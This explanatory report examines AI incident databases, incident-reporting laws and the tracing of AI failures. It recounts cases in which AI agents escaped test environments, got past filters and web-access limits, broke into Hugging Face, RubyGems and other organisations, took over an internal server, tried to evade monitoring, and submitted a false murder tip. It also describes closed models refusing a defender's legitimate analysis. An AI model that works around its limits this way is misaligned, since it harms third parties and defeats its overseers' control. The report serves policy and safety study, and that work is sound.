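The AI Incident Database collects public accounts of harm involving AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment.

An entry starts when someone submits a source, such as a news article or a court filing. If the database already covers the event, an editor adds the source to the existing entry. Otherwise, the editor checks whether at least one source supports the claim that a specific event involving an AI system caused harm, that the harm depended on the system, and that it went beyond ordinary inconvenience. The editor then writes a title and a short description, and names the system's developer, its operator, and whoever it harmed. Editors record what their sources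 allege and don't rule on every claim.

Near harm counts only if something outside the AI system prevented the damage. A robot's dangerous movement qualifies if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. Editors also normally leave out errors confined to testing. These rules are reasonable for a record of harm, but they exclude many warning shots. If the drug supplier's accountant had caught the ordering agent just before a hospital ran short, the database could include the case. It probably wouldn't include the same attempt if the agent's own safeguards had blocked the false stock records.

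The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, relies much more on software. Its AI Incidents Monitor gathers news articles from around the world. AI models group the articles into events and label each one an incident if harm happened or a hazard if it could have. OECD's *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), a typical entry, has an AI-generated summary, an explanation of the label, and a notice that the entry doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

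The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its events from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to sort them by type of risk, cause and severity. This helps users find, for example, every incident that began with an AI system's decision rather than a person's. But the tracker also lacks any event that the database missed, so finding a trend in both is no stronger evidence than finding it in one.

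### Do rising counts mean that AI is failing more often?

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 in the same database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. But ChatGPT's weekly users tripled over roughly the same period, from 100 million in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024. If AI use in general grew as much, the number of recorded incidents per user fell by about half. AI might have become safer, or journalists might have covered a smaller share of its failures.

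Atherton and McGregor warn against treating incident counts as safety rates without a figure for total AI use, and nobody has a good one. They expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and reporting in English. Harm inside private organisations or in routine government work is more likely to be missing. If newspapers take more interest in AI one year, that year will therefore look more dangerous even if AI did no more harm.

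The count also depends on what the database treats as one event. In the AI Incident Database, a second article or a later lawsuit doesn't create a new incident. The OECD's entry from August 2026 describes hacking by systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as a single event, although the three companies had by then disclosed at least five separate break-ins. If the OECD's monitor had already made entries from earlier articles about some of these break-ins, it would have counted them twice. Software that groups articles slightly differently could produce a different trend from the same news.

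None of these databases can show whether followers' systems fail more often than leaders' do. They are biased towards prominent companies. As a hypothetical example, suppose a leading developer has 100 million users and one failure per million users each year, and the press reports 20% of those failures. A follower has one million users and ten failures per million, but the press reports only 2%. The database would gain 20 incidents a year from the leader and one every five years from the follower, even though the follower's system fails ten times as often per user.

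Open-weight models make the comparison even harder. One downloaded copy might serve nobody or a million people, so even the developer doesn't know how many people use its model. Editors also name a developer only when a source identifies it. If a small company builds a product on a follower's model and doesn't say so, editors won't attribute the product's failures to the follower.

### What did developers find in their own records?

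Developers of closed models have much better evidence, if they look at it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its past tests of hacking ability. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems (quoted in Willison, 2026). The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest from April, and four of the runs affected the same organisation.

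This search missed an incident. In August, while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found another set of runs that had been connected to the internet. One of those runs contained a fourth break-in, from January. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is good but not conclusive evidence that few similar break-ins remain undetected in those records, because Claude was checking the work of other Claude models. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges are biased towards similar models, but that bias may be smaller here because their judges were scoring answers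 rather than looking for misconduct.

Less serious cases emerged in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that should have required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified them and briefed the White House.

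Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes one case in more detail. Claude Mythos Preview needed a scientific tool that a university hosted, but couldn't reach it. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, and exploited a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. It says the cases had minimal real-world impact. They are still useful as warnings, since the same habit could do far more damage in a system with more access.

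Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave fewer details than it otherwise would have. That is sensible, but it makes work harder for the editors of an incident database, who need to know what happened and to whom.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police was even easier to miss. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, among other things, but not filling in forms.

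The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they had not known about the tip but then found it in the website's records. So both organisations had a record of the failure, but neither noticed it for more than two months. The spam filter kept investigators from wasting time on the tip, but it removed the best chance that someone outside Anthropic would notice the failure.

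These cases are a small part of what developers have been examining. On September 26, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done things that outsiders would consider problematic. Unnamed sources said the models had escaped from test environments, hijacked websites and tried to get around the software that monitored them. Some episodes came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, some were failed attempts, and most had caused no known harm.

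The total is a poor measure of how often models misbehave, because these companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. In one test, where the task could only be completed by escaping the test environment, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts. A developer that tests its models heavily and reads the results will have more episodes to report than one that does neither, so judging developers by the number they report would reward those that don't look for problems.

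Some failures are noticed much faster than others. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises press reports about two cases at OpenAI. On September 20, an agent escaped from its test environment through a DNS resolver, part of the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but stopping the training run took about two more hours. In the other case, agents sent more than 16,000 requests to a United Nations trade website between April and June, getting around a filter that was blocking them. This became public only in late September, in an independent report based on data from the research firm Transluce.

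Outside testers also find failures. In early August, two testers reported further attempts, some successful, by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to break into other organisations' systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). One of the testers, AISI, documented 19 actions by Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But testers can find such failures only in models they have the time and permission to test, and they tend to start with the most capable ones.

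### What about developers who don't look?

Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an incident. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that after OpenAI's incident, developers quickly identified similar ones at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Having several developers can help people notice failures, because when one company discloses an incident, the others learn what to look for and would find it awkward not to look.

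But not every company discloses what it finds. During a test in May, Google's Gemini guessed login details to get into three real companies' websites. Bot Mutiny reports that Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. Google says the model stopped each time. If a developer has reported nothing, outsiders can't tell whether its models behaved well, it never checked, or it kept quiet.

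A small developer might also check carefully and find nothing. Anthropic's first search found one incident for every 47,000 runs. If another developer's models misbehaved at the same rate and it searched 5,000 similar runs, it would have only about a 10% chance of finding an incident. Twenty-eight such developers would together search about as many runs as Anthropic did and find about three incidents. But around 25 of them would find nothing, and each might reasonably conclude that its models were safe. They would learn more by pooling their results, but that would mean telling competitors about their failures.

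Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a plan for this kind of sharing. More than 120 organisations, including the chipmaker Nvidia, want companies to join a Shared AI Findings Exchange, whose members would have to disclose certain failures of AI agents and keep detailed records of them. The exchange could do a lot to reveal failures that careful companies would otherwise keep to themselves, but it would do less to reveal those of careless companies, which have little reason to join.

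Open-weight models leave a bigger gap, because their developers can search only their own tests, and many people who download a model probably keep no records. If someone running a downloaded model at home had sent the Philadelphia tip, the police might never have learned that it came from an AI.

### What does the law require developers to report?

California, New York and the European Union all have laws that require some developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and its powers to enforce them began a year later.

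| Law | Who must report | What they must report | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that injures someone | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Serious safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
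| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations | Serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Most of these duties concern events that have already done serious harm, which is late for a warning. California's law also covers some cases in which nobody has been hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is close to the early failures that Shah and Kokotajlo were arguing about, but the developer has to detect the deception before it can report it.

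All the deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. The Philadelphia tip was almost certainly too minor for any of these laws, but it shows how such deadlines work. Anthropic told the police nine days after discovering the tip, well within a 15-day limit, but 81 days after the model sent it. If a developer never searches its records, the deadline never starts. California requires its largest developers to publish how they identify critical incidents, but it doesn't prescribe a method. Requiring developers to keep records and search them regularly would probably achieve more than shortening the deadline.

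A report can also reach a government without reaching the other developers who need it. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and will publish an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027. Other developers tend to match a leading developer's new capability within four to eight months. By the time they read about the leader's accident in the summary, they might already have released a model with the same fault.

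Governments could also collect reports of smaller failures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) examines near-miss reporting, the balance between compulsory and voluntary reports, and how systems differ depending on whether a regulator or another agency runs them. In American aviation, pilots can voluntarily report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. The regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations. AI developers might be similarly willing to report a near miss to an agency that couldn't fine them for it.

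### Should the duty to report depend on size?

Matias and Zhang argue that rules based on computing power miss many of the systems that could cause harm. They think the risk from an AI agent depends more on how independently it acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools, many of them for finance and business operations. Half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

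Matias and Zhang are also worried about open-weight models. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. Since the developers of such models can't easily observe incidents, Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that adapt and deploy the models. They also think New York's law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strict standards for conflicts of interest.

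The drug supplier from the start of the report illustrates the gap. If a contractor had built its ordering agent from an open-weight model, only the contractor and the supplier could report the false stock figures. Neither trains frontier models, so the laws in California and New York wouldn't require them to report anything.

Fixed thresholds also become weaker as training gets more efficient. Moonshot apparently came close to GPT-5 with only an eleventh as much computing. A developer with the same advantage could nearly match a model at California's threshold and still be exempt.

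There is still a good case for thresholds. A developer knows how much computing it has used, so both it and the regulator can tell whether the law applies before anyone gets hurt. An agent's independence is much harder to measure and can change whenever a user connects it to a new tool. Leading developers also tend to reach dangerous capabilities first, so their failures are especially likely to teach others something new. They can afford the staff to investigate those failures, which a company of five people may not.

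A reporting system that covered everyone could produce more reports than anyone could read. If 200,000 agent tools each led to one report a year, an agency would receive almost 550 a day. Many would describe trivial errors, and a report of an agent locking out its overseer might go unread for months.

Matias and Zhang are right that a rule for large developers isn't enough, but that is a reason to add to it rather than replace it. Governments could keep the threshold and also require reports from anyone who puts an agent in charge of something important, such as a hospital's drug orders, whatever the size of the model. Companies that host open-weight models for others could also have reporting duties, since they can keep records. These rules would still leave out people who run models on their own machines, and it isn't obvious that any reporting law could reach them.

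### Are failures easier to notice with few developers or many?

If a few companies run nearly all the AI systems, most of the evidence of failures is in a few places, where someone could search it. But those companies could also keep what they find to themselves. With many developers, more failures happen where customers, hosting companies and outside researchers can see them, but more also happen where nobody keeps good records or has time to investigate.

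Suppose the leading developers have 100 small failures a year, and 25 become known. Followers then start using the same capability and have another 100 small failures a year, of which five become known. People now hear about 30 failures a year instead of 25, but the share they hear about falls from 25% to 15%. In the simple model with 50 small failures for every large one, the chance that a noticed small failure comes before any large one would fall from 93% to 88%.

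If the leaders are secretive, the result reverses. Suppose only two of their 100 failures become known, compared with five of the followers' 100. Adding the followers then raises the share of failures that become known from 2% to 3.5%, and the chance of a noticed failure coming first from 50% to 64%. So the effect of diffusion on noticing depends on how open the leaders would have been without it.

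The searches of 2026 suggest that leading developers can find failures that nobody else would. Anthropic could find the January break-in and the false murder tip only through its own records. But it began searching after a competitor's accident, and found the break-in while preparing to share its records with METR. A company far ahead of all the others, with no competitor's accident to learn from and no outsiders asking for its records, might have taken much longer to look.

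## Can a failure be traced to the system that caused it?

People sometimes notice a failure within hours and then take months to find out which AI system caused it. On May 12, 2026, RubyGems, a public library of software written in Ruby, stopped accepting new users because someone was flooding it with malicious packages. Security companies named the attack but couldn't explain its purpose. Four months later, outside researchers traced it to OpenAI's AI agents. In the meantime, OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face.

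Tracing a failure means establishing that an AI system was involved, which model it was, and who is responsible for it. Engineers can't repair a fault until they know which model has it, and regulators and courts can't make anyone pay for the damage or change their practices until they know who is responsible.

| Finding | Useful evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system was involved | The speed and number of actions, the style of the code, records from the affected computers | The victim |
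| Which model it was | Records of the model's requests and answers, its weights, samples of its output for comparison | The provider of a closed model, or whoever ran an open-weight one |
| Who is responsible | Account and payment details, the instructions the model received, contracts, safety checks | The developer, the operator and the user, and sometimes a hosting company |

A victim can therefore often tell that an AI attacked it, but usually needs someone else's records to learn which one.

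### How Hugging Face found its attacker

The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13, 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events to support this, but it didn't know which model the agents used, or even whether it was a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

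OpenAI learned of the intrusion from this announcement. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

On July 19, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about a test of its models' hacking ability. Nothing yet connected the alert to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found credentials for Hugging Face accounts among files the agents had collected and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them. An OpenAI server name and an account at a third company also appeared in both companies' investigations. OpenAI announced the link on July 21.

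At first, Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but didn't know whose agents were responsible, while OpenAI had the agents' records but didn't know the agents had attacked anyone. The server name was a good clue, but it wouldn't have shown on its own whether OpenAI was the attacker or another target. Even after the announcement, Hugging Face lacked much of the evidence. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reported on July 27 that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had publicly asked OpenAI to release the agents' records.

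Finding the source also changed the lesson of the incident. For five days it looked like a crime, and the obvious lesson was that attackers had begun to use AI agents. After July 21, it was evidence that a developer's models could attack another company without anyone asking them to. The agents were looking for answers to a test, and Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If nobody had traced the attack to OpenAI's models, people would probably have treated it as ordinary cybercrime and missed an important warning about AI.

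It took longer to establish which models were involved. On July 21, OpenAI mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it hadn't released. Forlini (2026) recounts in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then stressed in an interview that the company had described a combination of models and had mentioned only two. A week after its first statement, OpenAI described the unreleased model as an internal prototype. In its August report, it named the same two models and attributed most of the activity to the prototype. Only a few OpenAI staff had used that model, so no outsider had samples of its writing to compare with the attacker's.

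### What OpenAI had seen since May

OpenAI's records contained signs of trouble two months before the break-in. On May 8, during training, an agent with an impossible task tried to get internet access that its developers hadn't given it. Within days, agents were leaving notes on an internal server to share what they learned with each other. Around May 26, an OpenAI team noticed the notes and some unauthorised internet access.

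On June 27, staff followed up on a security alert and correctly traced the activity to agents in a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. The agents overloaded the server on July 4, and OpenAI discovered the next day that they had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed hacking tests on July 7. It says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know how significant the agents' communication was.

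In June, OpenAI knew that AI was involved, which test it came from and who was responsible, and it still let the test continue. Tracing a failure is easy when a company is looking at its own systems. It was harder to recognise that a nuisance on an internal server was an early version of something worse. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the report's main findings that OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week after it happened.

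One of the May events was not fully reported until September. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts on May 13 and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. He and other researchers thought the agents were looking for a way into the servers but found no sign that they succeeded. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), OpenAI replied that its August report had disclosed the May 13 event. That report describes an agent using someone's exposed credentials to look for a file, but the researchers said the activity appeared to go beyond that.

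Neither OpenAI nor the researchers found evidence that this was part of the July attack. Wiedermann-Moeller still believes that catching it in May could have prevented the July attack. He may be right, since both incidents involved the same target and the same kind of behaviour. But OpenAI's staff had noticed some of the agents' misconduct by late May and didn't treat it as urgent. They might have taken a complaint from Hugging Face more seriously than a strange message on their own server.

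### What outsiders can learn from public traces

The RubyGems attack shows how far people can trace a failure without the developer's records. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, worked from the packages the agents had left in public. They ran some of these through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, and it classified them as entirely AI-written. They point out that this was evidence that AI agents were involved, but not that the agents were OpenAI's.

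Identifying the developer required other clues. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed "oai" as their author. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI could have used the same label. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, was more convinced by the packages' similarity to agents that OpenAI had confirmed were its own. Those agents had taken over some disused wikis and collected the same sort of information using similar tricks.

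The attack's apparent pointlessness also suggested that AI agents were behind it. The agents went to great trouble to collect public documents from British local councils, which makes little sense for a criminal but would be normal for an agent that had been set a research task and couldn't open a web page. However, only OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning, so Kitts and colleagues couldn't determine why the agents chose this strategy or whether their attempt to steal users' keys succeeded. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI says the tasks were benign.

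OpenAI hadn't told RubyGems that it was responsible. Willison thought that either the company still couldn't find the attack in its own records, even after the Hugging Face incident, or it knew and kept quiet. According to Claims Journal, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised what had happened only after the outside researchers found the attack. This supports the first explanation, and it suggests that a provider's records help trace a failure only if the provider can find the failure in them.

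Hugging Face and OpenAI linked their investigations nine days after the July intrusion began. If someone had traced the RubyGems attack as quickly, OpenAI would have known about it around May 20, more than seven weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face.

### What a provider can see

Providers sometimes trace misuse themselves. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. It published a report on the attacks, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), in November. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

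Because the hackers were using Anthropic's servers, the company could see without the victims' help that AI was involved and which model it was. It still had to work out who the hackers were, and concluded with "high confidence" that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained to CyberScoop that the report gave others little way to check its conclusions. It contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations could search for on their own systems. He also thought existing tools could do everything the hackers had done. Anthropic had good reasons to keep some details private, but it also sells security products and has an interest in how people see its models. OpenAI handled this better after the Hugging Face incident by letting METR and Redwood Research, another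 AI safety organisation, examine how its models had behaved.

Later reports from Anthropic show what a provider can use to identify people. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) links a group of hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. Its evidence includes an operator's language and online nickname, and the group's methods and targets. The report says only that its conclusion is "consistent with" what others have published. Still, a company that can read an attacker's requests is much more likely to make such a match than a victim who sees only the results.

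Anthropic caught foreign spies while OpenAI missed its own agents, partly because developers watch their customers more closely than their experiments. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards during the hacking tests to measure what its models could do. It says the safeguards on its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. A model that only its developer can use should be the easiest to trace, but in this case it had the weakest supervision.

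### What if the attacker had run an open-weight model?

Suppose someone had run the agents that attacked Hugging Face on private machines, using Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2. Hugging Face would still have known from its log that AI agents were responsible, but it wouldn't have learned much more. Z.ai would have had no record of the attack, and nobody at OpenAI would have found the stolen credentials and got in touch.

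The police would still have had some leads. The agents stored files in an account at another company, and that company might have known who opened it or which machines had connected to it. If the attacker had rented those machines, the hosting company would have had payment details. But if the attacker had used their own computers and a false name, the police might well have been unable to trace them any further.

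Even an honest operator might not know that its agent caused a failure. OpenAI has a security team and monitoring tools, yet it learned what its agents had done only six or seven days after they finished. A small company running an open-weight agent over a weekend might have no alerts at all. The agent could break into another company's systems, finish its task and leave its operator no sign that anything had gone wrong. The victim would report a crime by an unknown attacker, and nobody would learn that it was an accident. Accidents with privately run models are therefore especially likely to look like misuse, which would make misaligned AI seem rarer than it is.

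Responsibility is also harder to assign when several parties have worked on a model. OpenAI trained the models that attacked Hugging Face, chose their task and ran them on its own machines. With an open-weight model, one company might publish the weights, a second remove the safeguards, a third connect the model to tools and a fourth give it the task. Each could reasonably argue that one of the others caused the harm. The Record noted that the Hugging Face incident was likely to raise questions about liability even though everyone knew whose models were involved.

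In one respect, the open-weight model helped the investigators. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but this meant sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. The company says that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

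Hugging Face saw a second benefit in running the model on its own systems, since the stolen credentials never left them. An attacker who runs the same model gets the same privacy. Providers could also solve the problem by giving trusted defenders less restricted access to closed models, which wouldn't require anyone to publish weights. OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access, but only after the attack.

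The Record wrote that it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face hadn't been able to use an open-weight model. OpenAI's later account suggests that it would have. The company's own monitoring raised the July 19 alert, and the credentials it found the next day would have led it to Hugging Face anyway.

### Can investigators recognise a model by its output or weights?

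Without a provider's records, investigators can compare what the attacker left behind with the output of known models. This works well under laboratory conditions. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a program to tell which of five chatbots had written a piece of text. It was right 97% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Some of the differences between the chatbots remained after another model reworded or translated the text.

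*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identifies a model by asking it carefully chosen questions. It distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy, using as few as eight questions. But this method works only while an investigator can still query the model. After an attack, only commands and scraps of code may remain, and these probably show less of a model's distinctive style than an essay does.

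Both methods also have a serious limitation: they can only choose from a list of known models. The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face wasn't on any such list. A program that can only choose among public models would have picked the wrong one, though perhaps a closely related one.

Longer lists of candidate models also make a match less reliable. Suppose a test recognises the right model 95% of the time and wrongly matches any other model 1% of the time. If ten models are equally likely to be responsible, about 91% of its matches will be correct. If there are a thousand, only about 9% will be correct, because the test will produce about ten false matches for every true one. These error rates are made up, but longer lists have the same effect on any test that sometimes matches the wrong model. Thousands of altered copies of open-weight models would make the problem even worse,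 because a slightly retrained copy is much easier to confuse with its original than an unrelated model is.

Comparing weights is more reliable. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examines whether two models began from separate random starting points or one descends from the other. The tests identified every related pair among 210 pairs of open-weight models, and they still worked after someone retrained one model for a new purpose. A stricter version can detect when a developer has reused only some of a model's parts.

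To use such a test, investigators need the attacker's copy of the model, which usually means finding the attacker's computer first. The weights then help establish which model the attacker was running, but not who the attacker is. The tests also can't detect every kind of descent. If a follower trains a new model from scratch on the answers of a leader's model, the two sets of weights have separate starting points, and the test will correctly classify them as independent. The follower's model may still write like the leader's and share some of its faults, so investigators might accuse the leader if they rely on style, or miss the connection if they rely on weights.

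It matters which model a failed system was built from, because other models built from the same base may share a hidden fault, while a fault from one contractor's retraining affects far fewer people. If investigators learn only that the system was "an altered copy of an open-weight model," they won't know where the fault came from.

### What if the harm happens away from computers?

Attacks on computers are unusually easy to trace to AI because the victim's machines record them, but an epidemic leaves no record of any help from AI. Suppose someone uses an AI model to solve the problems that had kept him from growing a dangerous virus, and people start to fall ill months later. Doctors can read the virus's genes, but the genes won't show whether its maker learned the technique from a model, a textbook or a colleague.

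Investigators would have to establish that the outbreak was deliberate, find the person who caused it, recover his conversations with the model and show that they made a difference. Even the first step could fail. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory. The FBI took nearly seven years to name the man it held responsible for mailing letters containing anthrax in the United States in 2001, and he had died by then.

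If he had used a closed model, the provider might still have his conversations, or it might have deleted them before anyone asked. If he had used an open-weight model at home, the only copy would be on his own computer. Even a complete record might not settle whether the model was responsible. A biologist might have managed without it, and a company facing lawsuits would hire experts to argue that he could have.

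An AI-assisted epidemic could therefore kill thousands of people without being a usable warning about AI. Many people might suspect that AI was involved, but those who already doubted the danger could point out that nobody had proved it. Smaller harms have the same problem. If a hospital's AI adviser leads doctors to make slightly worse decisions, each resulting death will look like an ordinary hospital death.

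### How does diffusion change each finding?

Fast diffusion probably makes it easier to establish that AI was involved in a cyberattack, because more defenders can analyse the attack with capable models of their own, as Hugging Face did. But the finding becomes less informative once most attackers use AI, just as it is no longer very informative to learn that a fraudster used email. For epidemics and other harms away from computers, diffusion makes AI's involvement harder to prove, because more of the conversations that could prove it take place on private machines.

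As capabilities spread, identifying the model behind a failure gets harder in almost every case. While only two or three developers have a model capable of a particular attack, investigators can ask those companies to search their records. Once open-weight models catch up, after four to eight months, the same attack could come from thousands of operators. Hugging Face was already in this position in July, since it couldn't rule out an open-weight model. Publishing weights gives investigators a reference copy to test, which they didn't have for OpenAI's prototype, but this will rarely make up for the longer list of suspects and the missing records.

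Diffusion interferes most with finding out who is responsible for a failure. A leading developer that runs its own model has the evidence, a reputation to protect and the money for repairs. Followers who alter and run each other's models often have none of these. Slow diffusion wouldn't solve the problem, since large companies can also fail to search their records. But after the RubyGems attack, outsiders at least knew which company to ask.

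Slow tracing also uses up the time that a warning provides. If tracing a failure takes four months, as it did with RubyGems, and repairing the fault takes another six, the repair will come ten months after the failure. By then, open-weight models will probably have had the capability for at least two months.

The overall effect depends on how many failures move to places without records. Suppose investigators can trace 60% of failures involving closed models and 10% of those involving privately run open-weight models. If the open-weight share of failures rises from one in ten to six in ten, the proportion of all failures that investigators can trace falls from 55% to 30%, even if they get no worse at tracing either kind.

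## What does the disclosure of software flaws show about sharing warnings?

Investigators who trace a failure to its cause have to decide whom to tell and when. Software security researchers have faced this choice for decades. Many people search the same programs for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. Whoever finds one can help either the people who repair it or the attackers.

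### How does coordinated disclosure work?

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it in private before publishing it. A typical case goes like this:

1. A finder, often an outside researcher, discovers the flaw.
2. The finder reports it privately to the vendor, the company or project that maintains the software.
3. They agree on a private period, often about 90 days, in which neither publishes anything.
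4. The flaw gets an identifier, usually a CVE number, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one.
5. The vendor writes and tests a fix.
6. The vendor publishes the fix, and one of them publishes a description of the flaw.
7. Users install the fix. Those who don't are in more danger than before, because attackers now know about the flaw too.

The private period is a compromise between telling only the vendor and publishing immediately. Ozment (2005) describes how finders used to tell the vendor and then wait indefinitely. In the 1990s, some lost patience and began publishing flaws on open mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which put pressure on vendors but also informed attackers. A deadline keeps some of that pressure, because the finder can publish if the vendor does nothing.

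The process is harder when one flaw affects many vendors. If one of them publishes its fix early, attackers can study it and target the others' customers, so all the vendors need to learn about the flaw early enough to release their fixes together. In June 2017, Google researchers told chipmakers about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of most modern processors. Chipmakers, operating system developers and cloud companies prepared fixes in secret for seven months. They planned to publish on January 9, 2018, but had to do so six days early because outsiders noticed odd changes to the public code of the Linux operating system and worked out much of the problem.

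Secrets are also harder to keep when more people know them. If each company has a 1% chance of leaking, five companies will keep a secret 95% of the time, but a hundred will keep it only 37%. If AI capabilities spread quickly, a finder may have to choose between telling a few leading developers, which leaves the others unprotected, and telling everyone, which is close to publishing.

### Do more searchers find a flaw sooner?

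The rate of rediscovery, or how often two people independently find the same flaw, gives some idea of how much extra searchers help. If rediscovery is common, someone else will probably soon find a flaw that one searcher misses, but if it is rare, each new searcher mostly finds flaws that nobody else was about to find.

Two studies from 2017 measured how often a software flaw is found by more than one party, with quite different results. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that 12.7% of serious flaws had more than one finder. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the think tank RAND, put the figure at about 5.7% after a year.

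| | Herr and colleagues | Ablon and Bogart |
|---|---|---|
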